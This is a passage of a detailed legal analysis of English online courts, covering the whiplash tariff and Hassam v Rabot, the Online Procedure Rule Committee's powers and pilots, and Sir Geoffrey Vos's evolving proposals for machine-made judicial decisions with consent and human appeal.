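If the doctor expects eight months of symptoms, the joiner receives £965. Some nervousness about driving would add £60, however long it lasted. Anyone with the table can look this up as well as a program could. If the doctor predicted ten months instead, the joiner would move into the next band and receive £545 more. The doctor now makes the judgement that the court used to make, and a forecast of how long a sore neck will last can easily be wrong by a couple of months. The doctor must also decide whether the joiner's anxiety is minor, because a diagnosable psychological disorder falls outside the tariff and needs a separate valuation.

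The tariff makes awards more certain but also lower. The average award for a nine-month injury had been around £2,600, and the first tariff cut it to £840. The tariff also leaves out differences between people that a judge would once have considered. A stiff neck may trouble a joiner who works overhead far more than an accountant, but both get the same sum for their pain unless a court finds the circumstances exceptional. *The Whiplash Injury Regulations 2021* then allow the court to add up to 20%, which would raise £965 to £1,158 at most. The valuation is easy to automate because Parliament decided that these differences should mostly not count, not because software improved.

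### When the neck is not the only injury

The tariff applies only to whiplash, but many people suffer another injury in the same accident. A court still values the other injury under the common law, which aims at full compensation. But the two injuries may have caused some of the same suffering. If the joiner's neck and wrist injuries disrupted sleep on the same nights, paying in full for each injury would compensate for that lost sleep twice.

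The Supreme Court dealt with the problem in *Hassam v Rabot* in March 2024. Paragraph 52 of the judgment sets out the method (O'Connor and Ellis, *Hassam v Rabot*, 2024). The judge finds the tariff sum, values the other injuries separately, adds the two, and then considers whether the total pays twice for the same suffering. According to Legal Futures' *Supreme Court rejects appeals in whiplash mixed-injuries case*, any deduction must come out of the common law part, because the tariff sum is statutory. The final award cannot be less than the other injuries would have brought alone.

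If a judge would award £2,500 for the joiner's wrist, adding £965 for the neck makes £3,465. The judge might then take off £400 for the sleepless nights and award £3,065. The total award cannot be less than £2,500, so the deduction cannot exceed £965. No formula fixes the deduction within that limit. Lord Burrows, who gave the judgment, acknowledged that the exercise would be "rough and ready".

The claimants and two groups of claimant lawyers argued for no deduction. They said the tariff could not be compared with common law damages because it pays less than full compensation. Lord Burrows answered that the tariff still compensates for suffering, even if only partly. The claimants' approach would have been the easiest to automate, because once someone had valued the wrist injury, that figure would simply have been added to the tariff amount.

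The insurers' side wanted to pay for the wrist injury only to the extent that it had caused suffering the neck injury had not. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls, who has also proposed that machines decide some civil disputes, had taken that view in dissent in the Court of Appeal. If the joiner's two injuries overlapped completely, the joiner would receive £965 for both, but could have received £2,500 by claiming for the wrist alone. Lord Burrows, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, called this "bizarre" and observed that Vos had recognised the difficulty without offering a solution.

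The sums in the case were small, but Lord Burrows noted that the decision could affect many thousands of claims. In all of them, the table that was meant to set the value of an injury now gives only one of the figures that a judge or negotiator has to weigh. A program could still calculate the limits of the award and reject an offer below the lower limit, but choosing a figure between the limits requires a view of how both injuries affected the claimant's life.

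### Who uses the portal, and what it has saved

The Ministry of Justice intended the portal to be simple enough for people without lawyers, but 89% of claimants since 2021 have had professional representation, according to the Law Society's *Whiplash reforms have impacted access to justice*. The Law Society represents solicitors, who have lost a great deal of this work, and it wants the small claims limit for these injuries cut to £1,500. It attributes the high rate of representation to the claims being harder than the government assumed, which is plausible for mixed injuries. Many people may also never find the portal themselves and reach it through a firm that advertises for claimants. The Law Society partly concedes this by asking for better search engine results and branding.

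People who use a lawyer probably lose part of a small award to the fee, since the winner of a small claim can rarely recover it. Using a lawyer may still be sensible. The joiner can use the table to look up what eight months of neck pain is worth, but not to check whether the medical report is right, answer an insurer that blames the joiner for braking, or decide how much to claim for the wrist. The insurer handles such claims every day, and its industry owns the portal.

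Insurers estimated, in figures they gave to the financial regulator, that the 2018 Act had made motor premiums £31 lower between 2021 and 2024 than they would otherwise have been. The government had forecast a saving of about £35 per policy. The insurers' estimate does not show how much of the saving came from fewer doubtful claims and how much from paying injured people less. The Ministry of Justice (2025) told Parliament that it would assess the portal's impact in a wider review of the reforms, which it planned to publish in spring 2026.

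## The 2022 Act and the Online Procedure Rule Committee

Briggs's final report suggested a separate committee to write simple rules for an online court. Ministers put the idea into two Bills that fell before becoming law, and then into the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022. The Online Procedure Rule Committee (OPRC) began work in June 2023 and produced its first rules ten years after Briggs's report. They took effect in September 2026, at first only for social landlords' claims to recover homes, in a handful of courts. The Act is much broader than these rules. It lets online rules provide for the "final determination" of a case by electronic means, and anyone who wants software to decide the joiner's claim might look to that provision for legal authority.

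### Two Bills that fell and one that passed

In February 2017, the government introduced the Prisons and Courts Bill, which covered prisons, whiplash claims and online procedure. It fell when Parliament dissolved for the general election that June. Ministers then brought back the whiplash clauses in what became the Civil Liability Act 2018, and the clauses on online rules in the Courts and Tribunals (Online Procedure) Bill in 2019.

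Tomlinson and Ahluwalia (2019) described the new Bill as laying the foundations for a White Book for the digital age, the White Book being lawyers' annotated volume of civil rules. They also thought the Bill needed a rethink. A committee of MPs examined it that July, and the minister explained its main clause in a debate republished on the website Parallel Parliament (2019). Rules could let people start, manage and resolve cases electronically. They could also move a case to a different court or tribunal, or bring together cases that would normally go to separate ones. A leaseholder in dispute with a landlord might welcome that, since the County Court deals with some housing disputes and a tribunal with others. This Bill also fell, because the parliamentary session ended in October 2019 before it had passed.

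The third attempt came in 2021, in a Bill better known for its changes to judicial review. According to Hansard, MPs debated two amendments about hearings. One would have let anyone choose to take part by non-electronic means. The other would have required non-electronic participation for people whose physical or mental condition prevented them from understanding or taking part in online proceedings. The minister, James Cartlidge, replied that the committee would make simple rules that "the average court user" could follow. This was a weak answer to the second amendment, which concerned people less able to take part than the average user. The Act, which became law on 28 April 2022, lets the court order that a person take part by non-electronic means if someone asks or the judge thinks it right.

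### What the rules can cover

The online procedure chapter of the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* runs from section 19 to section 33. The Lord Chancellor first makes regulations naming a kind of case from the civil courts, the family courts or the main tribunals. The regulations can define it by its legal basis, its facts, its value or the court that hears it, so the Lord Chancellor could bring money claims under £10,000 into the online procedure and exclude larger ones. The Lady Chief Justice must agree to regulations covering civil or family cases, and the Senior President of Tribunals, the judge who heads the tribunals, must agree to those covering tribunal cases. Both Houses of Parliament must then approve the regulations.

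Once that has happened, the online rules must require people to begin the case, or some part of it, electronically. The rules may also require them to conduct the rest of the case, including the hearing, electronically. In writing the rules, the committee must aim to make the procedure accessible and fair, the rules simple and simply expressed, and the resolution of disputes quick and efficient. It must also aim to support "innovative methods of resolving disputes", a phrase that supporters of AI could quote in their favour.

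People without a lawyer keep the right to use paper for everything except hearings. The joiner could still post a claim form and the homeowner could post a defence, but a company with a solicitor would have to use the website. This is more generous than the compulsory online court that Briggs had planned, but it costs more because HMCTS staff have to scan the paper.

The Lord Chancellor must also arrange support with the online process for people who have difficulty "accessing or using electronic equipment", but only as much as the Lord Chancellor considers "appropriate and proportionate". This duty would probably not cover a homeowner who uses a phone all day but cannot understand what a defence is, and it might not cover one who reads little English. Many people who come to court without a lawyer have this sort of trouble, and a better website may help them more than a helpline for people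 without broadband.

Section 24 concerns services that people use before going to court, such as an online mediation company. Online rules can provide for the electronic transfer of a dispute from such a service to a court. They can also let the court take into account, "for any purpose", what a party did or failed to do on the service. The rules may refer to a list of approved services kept by someone else, or to services that someone has certified. The section does not let the committee license or fine providers, but its rules could influence them through the parties. If a judge could order the joiner to pay costs for ignoring a reasonable offer on a listed service, the joiner would have a strong reason to use that service and take its offers seriously, whether a person or software made them.

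### Six members and the minister's powers over them

The Lady Chief Justice appoints three judges to the OPRC. The Lord Chancellor appoints a practising lawyer, someone who knows the advice sector and someone who knows how people use internet portals. Briggs had wanted a mainly lay committee, but Parliament created one in which four of the six members are judges or lawyers.

The Ministry of Justice's *New Online Procedure Rule Committee launched* (2023) announced the committee on 12 June 2023. The judicial seats went to the heads of the civil, family and tribunal systems, with Vos as chair. Brett Dixon has since held the lawyer's seat, Sarah Stephens the advice seat and Gerard Boyers the technology seat. The Master of the Rolls has chaired the committee so far, though the Act allows the Lady Chief Justice to choose any of the three judges. The next chair is therefore likely to be Sir Colin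 Birss, whom Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, describes as the incoming Master of the Rolls.

Before making rules, the committee must consult whomever it thinks appropriate and must normally meet. The rules must be signed by the chair and two other members, or by four members without the chair. The three judges can therefore make a rule that the other three members oppose, but those three need at least one judge to sign with them.

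The rules then go to the Lord Chancellor, who can reject them but must give written reasons. The Lord Chancellor can also notify the committee of a purpose that the rules should achieve, and the committee must then make whatever rules it considers necessary to achieve it. Ministers have a similar power over the ordinary civil rules. Section 28 gives the Lord Chancellor a more unusual power to amend or repeal any legislation, including an Act of Parliament, where this is "necessary or desirable" because of online rules or to make it easier to write them. The Lord Chancellor must consult the two senior judges but does not need their agreement. Both Houses must approve any change to an Act.

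Parliament has little control over the rules themselves, which take effect without a vote unless one of the Houses objects in time. UK Parliament's *Online Procedure (Rules and Practice Directions) Rules 2026 Work package* (2026) gives the history of the first set. Ministers laid the rules before Parliament on 26 June 2026. In July, a Lords committee made no comment on them, and a joint committee saw no reason to draw them to the attention of either House. They came into force on 7 September, five days before the period for objections ended. The same procedure would apply to more controversial rules.

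### Possession claims first

The committee could not make rules until the Lord Chancellor had specified which kinds of cases they could cover. The first regulations took effect on 30 April 2025, almost two years after the committee's launch. They cover property disputes in the courts and tribunals, and the division of money and property after a divorce. In Parallel Parliament's *Draft Online Procedure Rules (Specified Proceedings) Regulations 2025 Debate* (2025), the minister explained that the family rules would support websites that HMCTS already ran, while the property rules would be for new ones.

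HMCTS was by then building a digital service for possession claims, the project it had paused in 2022. Adam Smith-Roberts, a barrister, describes the committee's requirements for it in Gatehouse Chambers' *Change is coming to an (online) County Court (probably not) near you* (2026). The service must handle every kind of possession claim from start to finish, including enforcement, and give the judge and all parties one complete digital file. Staff will scan and upload anything that arrives on paper. After the pilots, parties with lawyers will have to use the service.

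The rules are short. The Online Procedure Rule Committee explained in *The Online Procedure (Core Rules and Pilot Schemes) Rules 2026 consultation* (2025) that the first part contains principles and the second contains core rules for every kind of online case. The third part is for particular kinds of case, but at first it only refers readers to a practice direction, a more detailed set of instructions. The committee wanted to test the possession procedure in the practice direction and move it into the rules once the service worked for everyone.

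People who answered the consultation mostly liked the plain wording but wanted more precision. The Law Society's *Online Procedure (Core Rules and Pilot Schemes) Rules 2026 consultation* (2026) supported the aims but asked for closer alignment with the existing rules, to avoid confusion. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers' *OPRC Consultation on the The Online Procedure (Core Rules and Pilot Schemes)* queried a provision on "reasonable public access" to decision-making. A rule short enough for a tenant to understand will leave gaps. In March 2026 the committee decided against filling them with a general provision applying the Civil Procedure Rules wherever the online rules were silent, because users would then have had to work out which of those rules applied. It preferred specific references, so a tenant with an unusual problem may still have to consult two sets of rules but will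 know where to look.

Website screens now contain much of what would once have been in a rule. Their design determines which question a tenant sees next and whether there is a box for the answer. Legal Futures' *Online rule committee will be catalyst for digital justice, says Birss* (2022) reported Birss's view that the OPRC would stop coders from effectively governing digital justice. The Online Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes of meeting on 17 June 2026* (2026) record that the design of a screen cannot make rules. A working group had already approved the possession screens for the committee, and any later change of procedural substance would go back to it for approval. Minor changes of wording would not normally need the full committee.

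The committee had also required HMCTS to let anyone see how the live system works without bringing or defending a claim. HMCTS showed members a prototype that takes a person through each step and explains why the service asks for each piece of information. Both measures should help catch misleading questions, but they would be less likely to catch a fault like the false trial fee on the Damages Claims Portal. To find that sort of error in advance, a reviewer would have to test the logic behind the screens, which a clickable guide does not show.

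In early September, New Law Journal's *Possession rules move online* (2026) named Bradford, Caernarfon, Huddersfield and Wandsworth as the pilot locations, and registered social landlords in England and community landlords in Wales as the first users. *First pilots under Online Procedure Rules go live* (Hilborne, 2026) reported at the end of the month that the service had opened in three county courts. Appeals and enforcement stayed under the ordinary civil rules for the time being, although the committee's requirements for the service had included enforcement.

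The law firm Excello Law explained in *Possession Claims Are Going Digital* (2026), based on a draft of the practice direction, that the service fixes the hearing date automatically and the case then follows a set timetable. A district judge still decides whether the tenant has to leave. The ordinary rules do not allow default judgment in possession claims, so a judge considers the case even if the tenant never replies, unlike the case of the homeowner who ignores the joiner's invoice. In many rent cases the judge must also consider whether eviction is reasonable, which cannot be settled by calculation.

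Smith-Roberts found possession claims an odd place to begin if the aim was early settlement. Tenants often refuse to agree to an order because they fear that the council will then treat them as intentionally homeless and decline to rehouse them. Starting there makes more sense as a way of testing the software, because social landlords bring similar claims in large numbers and have staff to learn the system. Smith-Roberts also noted that the programme appeared to have funding only until April 2027, although the full service was not due until that summer.

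Claims like the joiner's may be added next. According to LexisNexis's (2026) summary of the committee's January meeting, the courts minister had authorised work on regulations to add money claims, damages claims and employment tribunals, and officials expected them to take effect in August 2026. No such regulations appear in UK Parliament's *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 Work packageable things*, a list of instruments under the Act. The list is undated but includes the rules ministers laid in June 2026.

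The committee has limited control over what HMCTS builds. In February 2026 its members were dissatisfied that the government seemed to be building two digital services for different property disputes (Online Procedure Rule Committee, 2026). They had not known that the plan for the Property Chamber, the tribunal for such disputes, covered only certain types of case. They agreed to write rules for both services if necessary.

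### The digital justice system

Vos's larger plan concerns what happens before a claim. The Online Procedure Rule Committee set it out in July 2025 in its *Inclusion Framework and Pre-Action Model for the Digital Justice System*. The digital justice system would be a network rather than a new website, linking advice sites, ombudsmen's portals, mediation and arbitration services and the whiplash portal with the online courts. The committee's research suggested that most people's biggest difficulty was finding the right service among so many.

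In such a network the joiner might begin on a trade association's site, learn that the debt is recoverable, and invite the homeowner to a pre-action portal. If they failed to settle, the portal would send the invoice, the photographs and an agreed list of issues to Online Civil Money Claims, so that neither had to enter everything again. The services would need to share a data format and agree on what each item means. For example, a payment the homeowner offered "to settle" on the portal must not arrive at the court as an admission. The draft Pre-Action Model therefore asks providers to use common data formats, record how data and decisions came about, and publish their procedures for referring people elsewhere. It also asks them to be impartial, disclose conflicts of interest and show that they are financially sound.

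The draft Inclusion Framework defines people who might struggle with online procedures far more widely than the Act does, including those affected by poverty, poor English, disability, trauma or weak internet connections. It says text should suit a reading age of 9 to 11 where appropriate. Designers would complete a short assessment early on of who their service was likely to exclude, and publish figures on who used it and where people gave up. The committee also promised to consider a formal "Right to Challenge", under which an independent body could review features that shut people out. If HMCTS and private companies published these figures, researchers could see which groups abandon a claim or never answer one, which the courts' statistics on default judgments do not show.

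The committee acknowledged in 2025 that its statutory powers did not allow it to enforce the standards against private providers, though it suggested that compliance might later become a condition of appearing on an official list or connecting to HMCTS's systems. It also recognised that some providers might drop out if meeting the standards cost too much. A charity with two staff would find the reporting harder than an insurer would, and a network mostly of well-funded companies might best suit claimants with money.

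The plan has since become more modest. The Online Procedure Rule Committee's *Statement on future priorities and next steps*, published on 30 July 2026, announced a voluntary, non-binding Code of Practice on inclusion, data and the responsible use of AI. The committee had promised to respond to the 2025 consultation in early 2026, but now said the response would come with the code. In June, members had discussed an official list or accreditation scheme and noted that the government's role in directing people to services would need to be described carefully. A list would make the network much easier to use, but a minister may not want to appear to recommend a company that then gives someone bad advice.

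### AI in the committee's plans

The draft Pre-Action Model contains the committee's clearest statement on AI decisions. Under it, providers should have a person oversee every decision with legal consequences and let people request a human review. A final decision by a machine would fail this test, but it is less clear what would pass. Oversight might mean that a person approves each decision, or only that a manager checks a sample every month, and the review might be a fresh hearing or a quick check for mistakes. The standard also applies only to services outside the courts, where a ruling usually binds people because they have agreed to accept it.

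The committee has been cautious in describing technology's role inside the courts. The overriding objective in its draft rules, a statement of purpose that guides how judges read the rest, referred to disputes being resolved "by digital means". Sir James Dingemans, the Senior President of Tribunals, sent comments on the phrase. The members recorded in the Online Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes of meeting on 27 April 2026* (2026) that they had changed it to "using digital means", to avoid suggesting that technology rather than judges resolves disputes. The change is a good guide to what they intended, but it has little legal force as a limit on later rules, since the committee could change the wording back and the Act itself refers to disposing of cases "by electronic means".

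By June the members were discussing AI more broadly. They supported developing their plans "in the context of increasingly capable AI" and thought they might need expert help. Vos, who has his own proposal for AI decisions, expected to discuss legislation and AI at an upcoming meeting with the Lord Chancellor and the courts minister. The committee wanted to know the government's position before settling parts of its work.

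### Whether online rules could authorise an AI-made decision

The best argument that the committee already has the power starts from section 19, which allows online rules to require people to have their cases "disposed of by electronic means". Under subsection (8), this includes the final determination of a case "as a result of steps which the parties take, or fail to take". Together with the aim of supporting innovative methods, these words might seem wide enough to allow a rule that sends every disputed small claim to an AI system.

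But the wording of subsection (8) is narrower. If the homeowner never answers the claim, judgment follows from a step the homeowner failed to take. If the homeowner admits the debt, or both sides accept the same figure on the website, judgment follows from steps they took. A finding that the worktop was too short depends instead on how a person or a system assesses the photographs. The phrase would add nothing if uploading the photographs counted as a "step", because every judgment would then result from the parties' steps. Smith-Roberts compared the section to default judgments and to the accelerated procedure for unopposed possession claims, and assumed that people could always go to a judge if they needed one.

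Supporters can point out that subsection (8) only gives examples of what the wider power "includes", but they would still need to explain how a power over "practice and procedure" extends to choosing who decides. Section 23 gives the OPRC the powers that the Civil Procedure Rule Committee has over civil cases, with small exceptions, and nobody has supposed that the older committee could appoint a new kind of judge. The County Courts Act 1984 lists the judges of the County Court by office, including circuit judges, district judges, recorders and the more senior judges who may sit there, and only a person can hold any of these offices. When Parliament wanted court staff to carry out some judicial functions, it passed the Courts and Tribunals (Judiciary and Functions of Staff) Act 2018, which allows rules to give those functions to authorised members of staff and so does not cover a program.

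The courts would also read the Act cautiously. In *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), the Supreme Court quashed employment tribunal fees because they kept people from bringing claims, which the general power to charge fees did not authorise. A homeowner who had lost £2,400 in a decision made by AI could similarly argue that general words about electronic means do not take away access to a judge. The homeowner could also rely on the right to an independent tribunal established by law, under the Human Rights Act 1998.

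To avoid these problems, a minister might use section 28 to make regulations adding an approved AI system to the list in the 1984 Act. Taken literally, the section may allow this, since it applies to any enactment and the amendment would make it easier to write online rules for machine decisions. But the Supreme Court has read such powers narrowly. In *R (Public Law Project) v Lord Chancellor* (2016), it held that the Lord Chancellor's power to amend the legal aid Act did not extend to excluding most people who failed a residence test. Changing who may be a judge is a much larger step than adjusting a form or a deadline, and a court would probably hold that it needs a new Act. A careful minister would want one anyway, because if the system decided 20,000 cases before a court ruled the regulations unlawful, the validity of all those judgments would be in doubt.

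The lower levels of machine involvement raise fewer difficulties. Online rules can clearly allow defaults and admissions to be processed automatically under fixed rules. A judge who reads an AI system's summary, or adopts its draft after properly considering the case, still decides the case. If the judge signs the draft without reading it, the losing party could argue that no judge had decided the case, but would find that hard to prove.

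### Automatic online conviction

Parliament used the same Act to allow some convictions without a judge. Section 3 of the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* creates an "automatic online conviction option" for certain minor criminal offences. Only magistrates can try these offences, none can lead to prison, and ministers must have named each one in regulations. While the Bill was before Parliament, the government suggested starting with fare evasion on trains and trams, and fishing without a rod licence.

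An adult accused of such an offence would receive an electronic notice offering the option. Someone who intended to plead guilty could agree online to the conviction and a penalty fixed in advance, mainly a fine. No magistrate would look at the case, and the software would have no discretion over the penalty. A magistrates' court could later set the conviction aside if it appeared unjust. Someone who wanted to plead not guilty, or who thought a magistrate might be more lenient because of their low income, could choose the ordinary process instead.

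This procedure applies fixed rules with the person's consent, and no AI weighs evidence. Even so, Parliament spelled out the offer, the agreement, the penalty and the way to undo a mistake. It would therefore be strange if section 19 implicitly allowed software to decide disputed claims against people who had not agreed to it. The comparison is not conclusive, because a conviction carries a stigma that a debt does not, and Parliament may have taken more care over crime. A person who pleads guilty online may also not understand what they are agreeing to. A traveller with a good defence might accept a fixed fine to end the matter, and the power to set the conviction aside would help only if the traveller later realised the mistake.

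It is not clear that ministers have ever brought the scheme into force. The Act left them to choose the date, and the scheme cannot operate until they have named the offences.

### A ruling that takes effect if nobody objects

One kind of AI decision might fit the existing Act better. Suppose the rules for money claims let an AI system read the joiner's claim and the homeowner's defence, then send both parties a proposed result of £2,400, with reasons. Either party could object within 14 days, online or by post, and a district judge would then hear the case from the beginning. If neither objected, the court would enter judgment for the proposed sum. Nobody would have to call the system a judge, because the judgment would follow from the parties' failure to object, which is close to the wording of subsection (8).

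The bulk claims centre already worked much like this in 2015, when an officer's proposed instalments took effect unless someone objected. But the debtors there had admitted what they owed. By filing a defence, the homeowner has already asked for someone to decide the dispute, and could reasonably complain that two weeks' silence should not cancel that request. A court might agree and hold that the machine had in substance decided the case. The scheme would be easier to defend if each party had to click to accept the proposal, as a defendant must under the automatic conviction option. The outcome would then be a settlement, which the Act plainly allows, but the scheme would resolve fewer cases because people who ignored the message would still need a judge.

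## Sir Geoffrey Vos's proposal that machines decide some disputes

Sir Geoffrey Vos, who chaired the OPRC while he was Master of the Rolls, expected machines to replace judges in some kinds of case, but accepted that the courts would need new legislation first. He spoke about this repeatedly between 2022 and his retirement in October 2026, and his conditions changed over that time. In 2023 he wanted the loser to be able to appeal to a human judge. By August 2026 he wanted the parties to agree beforehand to a machine deciding their case, and he treated the appeal as a matter for debate. His speeches contain no draft rule, financial limit or timetable, so his position was more a prediction with conditions than a proposal.

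### Two conditions in 2023

Susskind introduced Vos and chaired the panel at the Society for Computers and Law's *Sir Brian Neill Lecture 2022* (2022), an event on the future of dispute resolution. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Vos told a meeting of commercial judges in Sydney that AI would find relevant precedents, make sense of large quantities of evidence and help parties settle. In his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*, Vos (2026) quoted those remarks to show that his view had not changed since. But the remarks described AI only as an aid and did not include machines giving judgment.

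He went further on 14 June 2023, two days after the government announced the OPRC, in an online talk to the Law Society of Scotland. *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (Vos, 2023) began with Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer whose court submissions relied on six bogus cases from ChatGPT. Schwartz had asked whether one of the cases was real, and the program's answer was yes. Vos therefore knew how unreliable the software could be when he said that AI might "at some stage" take some decisions, very minor ones at first.

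Vos thought the parties would have to know whether a judge or a machine had made a decision, and would always need the option of appealing to a human judge. He did not say whether that judge would rehear the case or only review the decision for errors, though the word "always" suggests that parties would not need permission to appeal.

Vos suggested that people might come to trust a machine to decide commercial and compensation disputes sooner than many expected. He excluded "intensely personal" decisions, such as those about the welfare of children, because he thought people were unlikely ever to accept them from a machine. Since he did not argue that the software would decide such cases badly or that the law prohibited it, the boundary depended on public opinion, and he would have to move it if opinion changed.

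Vos supported his prediction that people would come to trust machine decisions by comparing them with medicine, where software trained on far more skin cancers than any doctor has seen already gives useful advice. The comparison has the same weakness as Susskind's drill analogy, because a laboratory test can show whether a mole is cancerous but not what was said in a disputed conversation about a kitchen.

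### Mechanical decisions and human ones

In March 2024 Vos told a Manchester conference that judges could use AI to summarise complex material, according to New Law Journal's *Judges must get to grips with AI* (2024). In Oxford that November, he set out a much broader view in *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?* (Vos, 2024), which arranged decisions along a spectrum. At one end were broadly mechanical ones, such as the amount of a pension, a welfare benefit, or damages for an injury and lost earnings. He expected people to become fairly relaxed about machines making these decisions, particularly if they could appeal to a human judge.

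Decisions he thought depended on empathy were at the other end. His examples were whether to take a child from its parents, whether to switch off a life support machine, whether provocation should make a murder less serious, and how far an offender's emotional circumstances should affect the sentence. Everything more complex than a calculation but less personal than these lay in between. The joiner's claim belongs in this middle group, which probably contains most disputes that reach a civil trial.

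Vos thought people's confidence in AI, the higher cost of using humans, and ethics or fundamental rights should determine where on the spectrum AI was acceptable. Cost fits oddly in this list because it explains why a court might use a machine without showing that it should. Vos treated cost mainly as a danger. If an AI system could write a judgment in minutes and a judge needed days or weeks to check it, he expected the judge to accept the draft eventually.

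Marc Clément, a French administrative judge, had told Vos at a conference the week before that European rules restrict decisions a machine makes alone, but an official can comply by signing a schedule of decisions the machine has prepared. In 2026 Vos imagined a judge with 1,000 such drafts. Reviewing them would take about 83 hours, or two weeks of full-time work, at five minutes each, and about six months at an hour each. A court that had bought the software to clear a backlog would be strongly tempted to allow only five minutes each.

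Vos's economic argument may be the most important part of his thinking, because it casts doubt on human sign-off, which sounds like the safest option. If he was right, a ban on AI-made decisions could leave judges signing rulings that machines had effectively made.

### A possible right to human consideration

Vos doubted that existing law could prevent this. At the time, Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, gave people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that had legal effects on them. Because of the word "solely", this right did not cover decisions that a person formally approved.

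He also said that requiring people's consent would serve no practical purpose, because companies could collect it as routinely as websites do for cookies. Telling people in advance that a machine would decide would not solve the problem either, he said. He had included such notice as one of his two controls the year before, and he would make consent his main condition two years later.

Vos instead suggested, very tentatively, a fundamental right to "material human consideration" of decisions that require empathy or emotional intelligence. He offered it as a starting point for debate and immediately acknowledged that it is hard to say which decisions involve emotion. An injured pedestrian may be upset to receive less than expected from a machine, even if the award was a matter of arithmetic. "Material" also needs a definition. Presumably the person would have to engage with the evidence and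 not merely sign the decision, but Vos did not say how much reading that would involve.

The right would probably not help the joiner or the homeowner, since a dispute over £600 of worktop requires care more than empathy. Vos intended it to protect people at the far end of his spectrum. In most civil cases, it would not limit the economic pressure he had described.

### Second thoughts in 2025

Six months later, in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos (2025) told a conference at Durham University that his earlier statement had perhaps been "too unequivocal". Others had persuaded him that some parents or relatives might prefer a machine to take the emotion out of a decision about custody or the end of a life. He recalled a school debate in which the prevailing view was that nobody would ever accept speed cameras. He still doubted that people would easily accept machine decisions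 in such personal cases, but he no longer ruled it out.

On the law, however, Vos became more doubtful that machines could decide cases. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Human Rights Act 1998 applies in the United Kingdom, guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". In Oxford he was unsure whether Article 6 would stop a machine from deciding, because someone might one day show that its decisions were fair and impartial. In Durham he thought an AI system probably could not be such a tribunal, though he could see both sides.

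His first reason was that a machine's training dictates its answers. He conceded that upbringing and education shape judges too, so this did not settle the matter. For him, the crucial difference was that machines cannot feel mercy or sympathy. This is hard to reconcile with his favourite example, the calculation of lost earnings, in which a judge is not supposed to be merciful. If an absence of feeling disqualifies a machine from being a tribunal, it does so for that calculation as much as for the custody of a child. Vos also thought that if a machine could not be a tribunal, a court might breach Article 6 whenever machine learning merely informed its ruling, and the article might need softening.

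He gave a better reason for treating courts differently from the government departments that already use software to calculate pensions. Someone who receives the wrong pension can challenge it in court, but a court's decision is "the end of the road". As he recognised, this reason weakens if the loser can appeal from the machine to a judge. His comparison between a machine's judgment and an official's decision therefore depended on the right of appeal, which would also reassure the public.

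In October 2025, Vos spoke to lawyers and software developers at the Legal Geek conference in London. In the speech, *What a difference a year makes*, he said nobody could really tell him why AI should not assess personal injury damages from the published cases (Vos, 2025). AI would take a couple of minutes, he said, while the wait for a judge "might be more like two years". He gave three reasons for hesitating: a court's decision is the last resort, machines will arguably never fully imitate human emotion and insight, and a machine's decision reflects the state of knowledge when it was trained. Because of this last limit, the law might stop developing if people could no longer check or second-guess the results. He ended without making a recommendation, asking the audience to think about what they wanted human judges to decide.

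### How mechanical are personal injury damages?

Vos used the injury example more than any other, and parts of it are as mechanical as he suggested. Lost future earnings are usually calculated by multiplying the yearly loss by a figure from published actuarial tables. If the joiner's damaged wrist costs £10,000 a year and the right multiplier is 12, the award is £120,000. Software or a calculator can do this multiplication instantly.

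Arriving at the £10,000 is difficult because somebody has to decide whether the joiner would have carried on fitting kitchens until retirement, whether the pain comes from the accident or from twenty years of lifting, and whether a supervisory job is a realistic alternative. A system trained on past awards could estimate how judges usually answer such questions, but it would still have to choose between two medical experts who disagree. Vos had seen how hard valuation can be when he dissented in *Hassam v Rabot*, the whiplash case about overlapping injuries.

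Vos also assumed in his example that blame had already been settled. He was describing the assessment of an award, which is one stage of a case. His idea is therefore more practical than the phrase "AI judge" implies, because many insurers accept responsibility and argue only about the amount. But the example has little bearing on claims like the joiner's, where the parties disagree about what happened.

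The comparison between two minutes and two years also needs some adjustment. The average wait for a trial outside the small claims track is nearer 16 months. Serious injury claims often take longer, partly because doctors have to wait to see how well the claimant recovers. A machine would need the same medical evidence, but it could remove the wait between the evidence being ready and a judge being free, which may still be many months.

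### Consent takes over in 2026

Vos spoke about machines deciding disputes at least four times in his last year in office. At the Old Bailey in February, he called for human judges to remain central to final decisions affecting people's lives, and asked when someone should be able to consent to a machine's ruling instead, according to New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026). At a conference of law teachers in Exeter in April, he predicted that machines would decide routine legal questions. But he expected human judges to keep developing the law, as Legal Futures reported, and to make the final appellate decisions about people's basic rights.

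In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, a speech to Scottish judges in Edinburgh on 30 April, Vos (2026) said it was "now inevitable" that economics would lead to machines informing or directing routine judicial decisions. "Informing" could mean only giving the judge a summary, but he also said that dedicated programs would be able to decide many routine cases as reliably as judges. He expected courts to use them at first only with the parties' agreement, which would "rapidly become automatic" once people saw how much time and money the programs saved.

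Vos drew support from a report by academics at Le Club des Juristes in France, which had recommended considering algorithmic systems for compensation claims. He also mentioned that AI already informs judges in China, Brazil and Argentina. These examples show that courts under pressure will adopt such tools, but not that the people in those courts are content with the results. Vos warned that machine-made decisions could cause great dissatisfaction unless governments introduced them carefully.

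In the same speech he said people should give up a human decision only "with their eyes open", after fully informed consent and new legislation. Automatic acceptance seems unlikely to be fully informed. Vos did not explain why consent would work better in court than on websites, where he had dismissed it in 2024. It may work better because a court can offer a real alternative. The homeowner could refuse a machine decision and wait for a district judge, whereas someone who refuses a website's terms usually has to leave. However, that choice becomes less real as the wait for a judge gets longer.

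Vos's central argument in Sydney on 18 August 2026 was that it was essential to the rule of law to resist machine-made judicial decisions without the parties' fully informed consent. With consent, he thought courts might begin with largely algorithmic questions, such as damages for personal injury and medical negligence, or the valuation of shares when a minority shareholder falls out with the people who control a company. In such a shareholder dispute, a court can order the majority to buy the shares at a fair price, but the two sides' accountants often disagree widely over what the company will earn. The machine would have to choose between their forecasts before it could calculate the price.

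Vos also thought people would probably accept "machine-enabled resolution of small disputes at first instance" for economic reasons. This is the closest he came to the joiner's claim. He did not say how small a dispute he meant.

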